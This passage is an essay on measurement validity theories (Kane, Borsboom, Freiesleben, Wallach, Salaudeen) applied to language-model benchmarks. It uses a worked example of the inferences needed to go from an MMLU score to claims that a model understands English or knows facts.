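In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that this combines two incompatible concerns, because evidence about what a score means can't by itself justify a use, and a harmful use doesn't change what the score means. Others complain that the theory requires so much evidence that nobody could finish collecting it. Shepard (2016) answers that Kane's procedure solves this problem by helping testers identify the claims that most need investigation.

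### An ability that causes the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a much shorter definition in *The Concept of Validity*. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer meets this standard because temperature is real and changes in it move the mercury. On this view, correlations and practical benefits may be evidence that a test is valid, but they do not make it valid.

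By Borsboom's definition of validity, the makers of a language benchmark would have to show that models have some property that deserves the name "understanding", and that models with more of it score higher for that reason. If a group of models all read exam questions well, their scores differ mainly because some know more facts than others. The exam then doesn't measure reading ability in that group, even if every correct answer depends on reading. So a model can understand a test's questions when the test isn't a valid measure of understanding.

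### Which theory suits language models?

The philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben (2026) defends the network theory in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. He argues that Borsboom's definition is too demanding for language models because we don't know what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. Researchers have traced some narrow behaviors, such as adding numbers or recalling facts about Paris, to parts of a model, but they haven't done this for anything as broad as reasoning. Messick's and Kane's accounts avoid this problem, but Freiesleben thinks they offer little help in defining the ability being measured.

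His procedure has four steps, which he illustrates with reasoning:

1. Researchers draw up a network that connects the ability to specific tasks and to other abilities.
2. They build a benchmark for each task, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and check that it represents the task well.
3. They combine the task scores into a score for the ability and check whether it correlates with scores for other abilities as the network predicts.
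4. If it doesn't, they revise the benchmarks or the network. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because the field has little experience in validating them.

He would start from theories of human intelligence, partly because people who hear that a model can "reason" will expect it to have the related abilities a person would have. He accepts that the right network for language models may be different.

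Even in psychology, Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with nomological networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben expects this work to be easier with language models, because testers can give one model any number of tasks, while human volunteers get tired and leave.

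The general factor is a harder problem for him. Scores on most benchmarks rise together, so reasoning is likely to correlate positively with working memory, as he predicts, even if both tests are poor. In his example, he also predicts that reasoning will be unrelated to emotional intelligence. That prediction would probably fail among models of very different sizes, because large models do better on both tests. A useful network for language models would need more exact predictions, such as how strongly two abilities correlate among models of similar strength.

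Borsboom and his colleagues hold that correlations, however large, are never enough to show that a test measures an ability. Their position is strongest for language models, because these allow experiments that would be impossible with people. Researchers can disable part of a network or train two copies of a model on different texts. Suppose they disabled the components that track who did what to whom. If scores then fell on questions that depend on such relations but not on questions about dates, the researchers would have causal evidence that correlations could not provide. Freiesleben replies that if an ability does cause the scores, the expected correlations should appear anyway, so checking for them is at least a necessary step.

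A defender of Kane can argue that people must decide now whether to use a model, and can't wait for a complete theory of understanding. Freiesleben partly agrees. He expects ideas from Messick and Kane to become more useful as attention turns to the legal and ethical consequences of scores, and he notes that Kane himself thought claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network. The theories can therefore work together. A network can define "understanding", experiments can test whether understanding causes the scores, and Kane's procedure can identify the inferences that still lack evidence.

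### Starting from the concept or from the claim

Two groups have turned these ideas into procedures for AI evaluation. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, start from the concept and distinguish four levels. The background concept is everything that people mean by a term. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, including what observers should look for. The measurement instruments are the questions, instructions and scoring rules, and the measurements are the resulting scores.

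They argue that AI researchers often go straight from the first level to the third. For example, two well-known benchmarks for stereotypes gave only general definitions and left crowd workers to decide for themselves what a stereotype is. The workers could reasonably disagree about whether a true generalization counts.

The missing level matters because it gives outsiders something to criticize. Wallach and colleagues describe an attempt to measure text that demeans social groups. People with disabilities might point out that a definition of such text omits the habit of calling them "inspirational". They could notice this omission by reading the definition, but would have trouble finding it in a scoring program. A linguist could likewise read a definition of language understanding and ask why it leaves out negation or pronouns.

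Wallach and colleagues then examine validity from seven angles. Three of them go beyond a comparison of similar and dissimilar tests:

- Content validity concerns whether the definition covers the important parts of the concept and whether the questions match the definition.
- Predictive validity concerns whether scores predict something outside the test.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people build the test and act on its results.

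In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) first ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which testers can measure directly, or a construct. Accuracy on textbook algebra problems is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. The further a claim goes beyond what the testers measured, the more evidence it needs.

They illustrate this with GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry is close to what GPQA measures, so anyone making it mainly has to show that the questions cover those subjects well and that the result holds in other settings. A claim that higher GPQA scores predict higher scores on doctoral qualifying exams also needs a comparison with those exams. Anyone claiming that the model has general reasoning ability would have to rule out memorization and specialized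 knowledge as explanations for the score, and show that GPQA scores agree with other measures of reasoning.

Salaudeen and colleagues see an advantage in working backward from existing scores, because nobody can build a new benchmark for every claim. A test that fails to measure reasoning may still predict something useful. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) is much harsher and calls many benchmarks "largely useless" because they lack evidence of construct validity. That goes too far if it means the scores support no claims at all. A score may support a narrow claim well even when a broader one remains unproven.

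### From 90% on MMLU to "this model understands English"

Suppose a model scores 90% on MMLU. A company announces that it understands English and offers it to tenants who want their rental contracts explained. The argument from the score to this use has four inferences:

| Inference | Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model answers about 90% of these questions correctly | a checked answer key and similar results with different prompts | errors in the key or the scoring program produced the figure |
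| Generalization | It would do about as well on new questions of the same kind | new, private questions in the same subjects | it had seen the questions or used cues in the options |
| Extension | It understands English | tests in which the answer depends on the wording and the model can't recall it | it knows the facts and needs only a few content words |
| Use | Tenants can rely on its explanations | a trial with real contracts and a count of harmful errors | skill with short questions does not carry over to long contracts |

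The scoring inference is the easiest to defend. If the 15,908 questions were a random sample, a score of 90% would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The wording of the prompt can change the score by more than that, so the company should report results for several prompts. Despite both problems, the company can still conclude that the model answers roughly 90% of the questions correctly, as long as someone has checked the answer key.

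The next inference depends on how the makers chose the questions. According to Cronbach and Meehl, the usual way to support it is to define the full range of possible questions and sample from it systematically. MMLU's makers did not sample this way, so we can infer little from the half-point margin about how the model would do on questions that other people would write on the same subjects. The company could pay experts to write new questions and keep them private. If earlier exposure to MMLU's questions had raised the model's score by five points, it would get about 85% on the new set. The company would have to lower its figure, but could still say that the model answers most such questions correctly.

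Most of the work is in extending the claim to understanding English. The company first needs to define understanding. It might say that a model understands English if it can work out what ordinary English texts mean, including when the meaning depends on grammar. Bender and Koller would reject this definition. More test results can't settle that dispute, but the company can tell its customers what it means by "understands".

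The MMLU score does provide some support, but the model may be getting by on factual knowledge and content words. To test this, the company could use clauses from invented contracts, such as:

> The tenant does not have to pay for repairs unless the landlord gave her written notice.

Suppose a clause frees the tenant from paying unless the landlord gives written notice, and a test question asks whether it still does so after the landlord has given notice. The answer is no, but it becomes yes if "unless" is changed to "if". General knowledge of rental law can't supply both answers, because the facts are the same and only one word has changed. A model that gives the same answer to both versions has failed to use that word. The benchmark's makers would need many such pairs, covering negation, pronouns, word order and other features of English, and scores from human readers for comparison.

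The company should also vary the format, because a model might choose the right option but give a wrong explanation in its own words, which would matter a great deal to a tenant. If the model did well on all these tests, the company would have a good case that the model understands English in the sense the company defined, though most of the evidence would come from the new tests and not from MMLU.

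Even then, the company would not have shown that tenants can rely on the model. In a 20-page contract, a definition on page 2 may change the meaning of a clause on page 17. A trial could compare tenants who use the model with tenants who read the contract alone or ask an adviser, and count how often each group misunderstands something that costs them money. A model that makes a serious error in 2% of its explanations might still be better than no help but worse than an adviser. The company needs to answer this question before it offers the service, whether the question falls outside validity, as Cizek argues, or within it, as Kane does.

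### The narrower claim about facts

Suppose the company says only that the model knows undergraduate-level facts. The first two inferences remain, but the company should report results for MMLU's college-level subjects instead of relying on the overall average, and set aside questions that mainly test calculation or reasoning.

The extension is much shorter, because many of the questions ask directly for the kind of fact the claim is about. In Salaudeen and colleagues' terms, the claim is close to a criterion. The main rival explanation is that the model recognizes the right option or a familiar quiz question but can't produce the fact elsewhere. The company can check this by rewording the questions and removing the answer options.

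To claim that its model knows a lot, the company doesn't need a theory of understanding, or tests of negation and pronouns to prove that the model reads well. A model that misreads a question may lose credit for a fact it knows, but it will rarely gain credit for one it doesn't, so poor reading tends to make the score underestimate the model's knowledge.

Researchers could meet even Borsboom's standard for factual knowledge. They can teach a new fact to one of two matching models, as Singh did with secret answers, and check the effect on the score. Nobody yet knows how to add a measured amount of understanding to a model.
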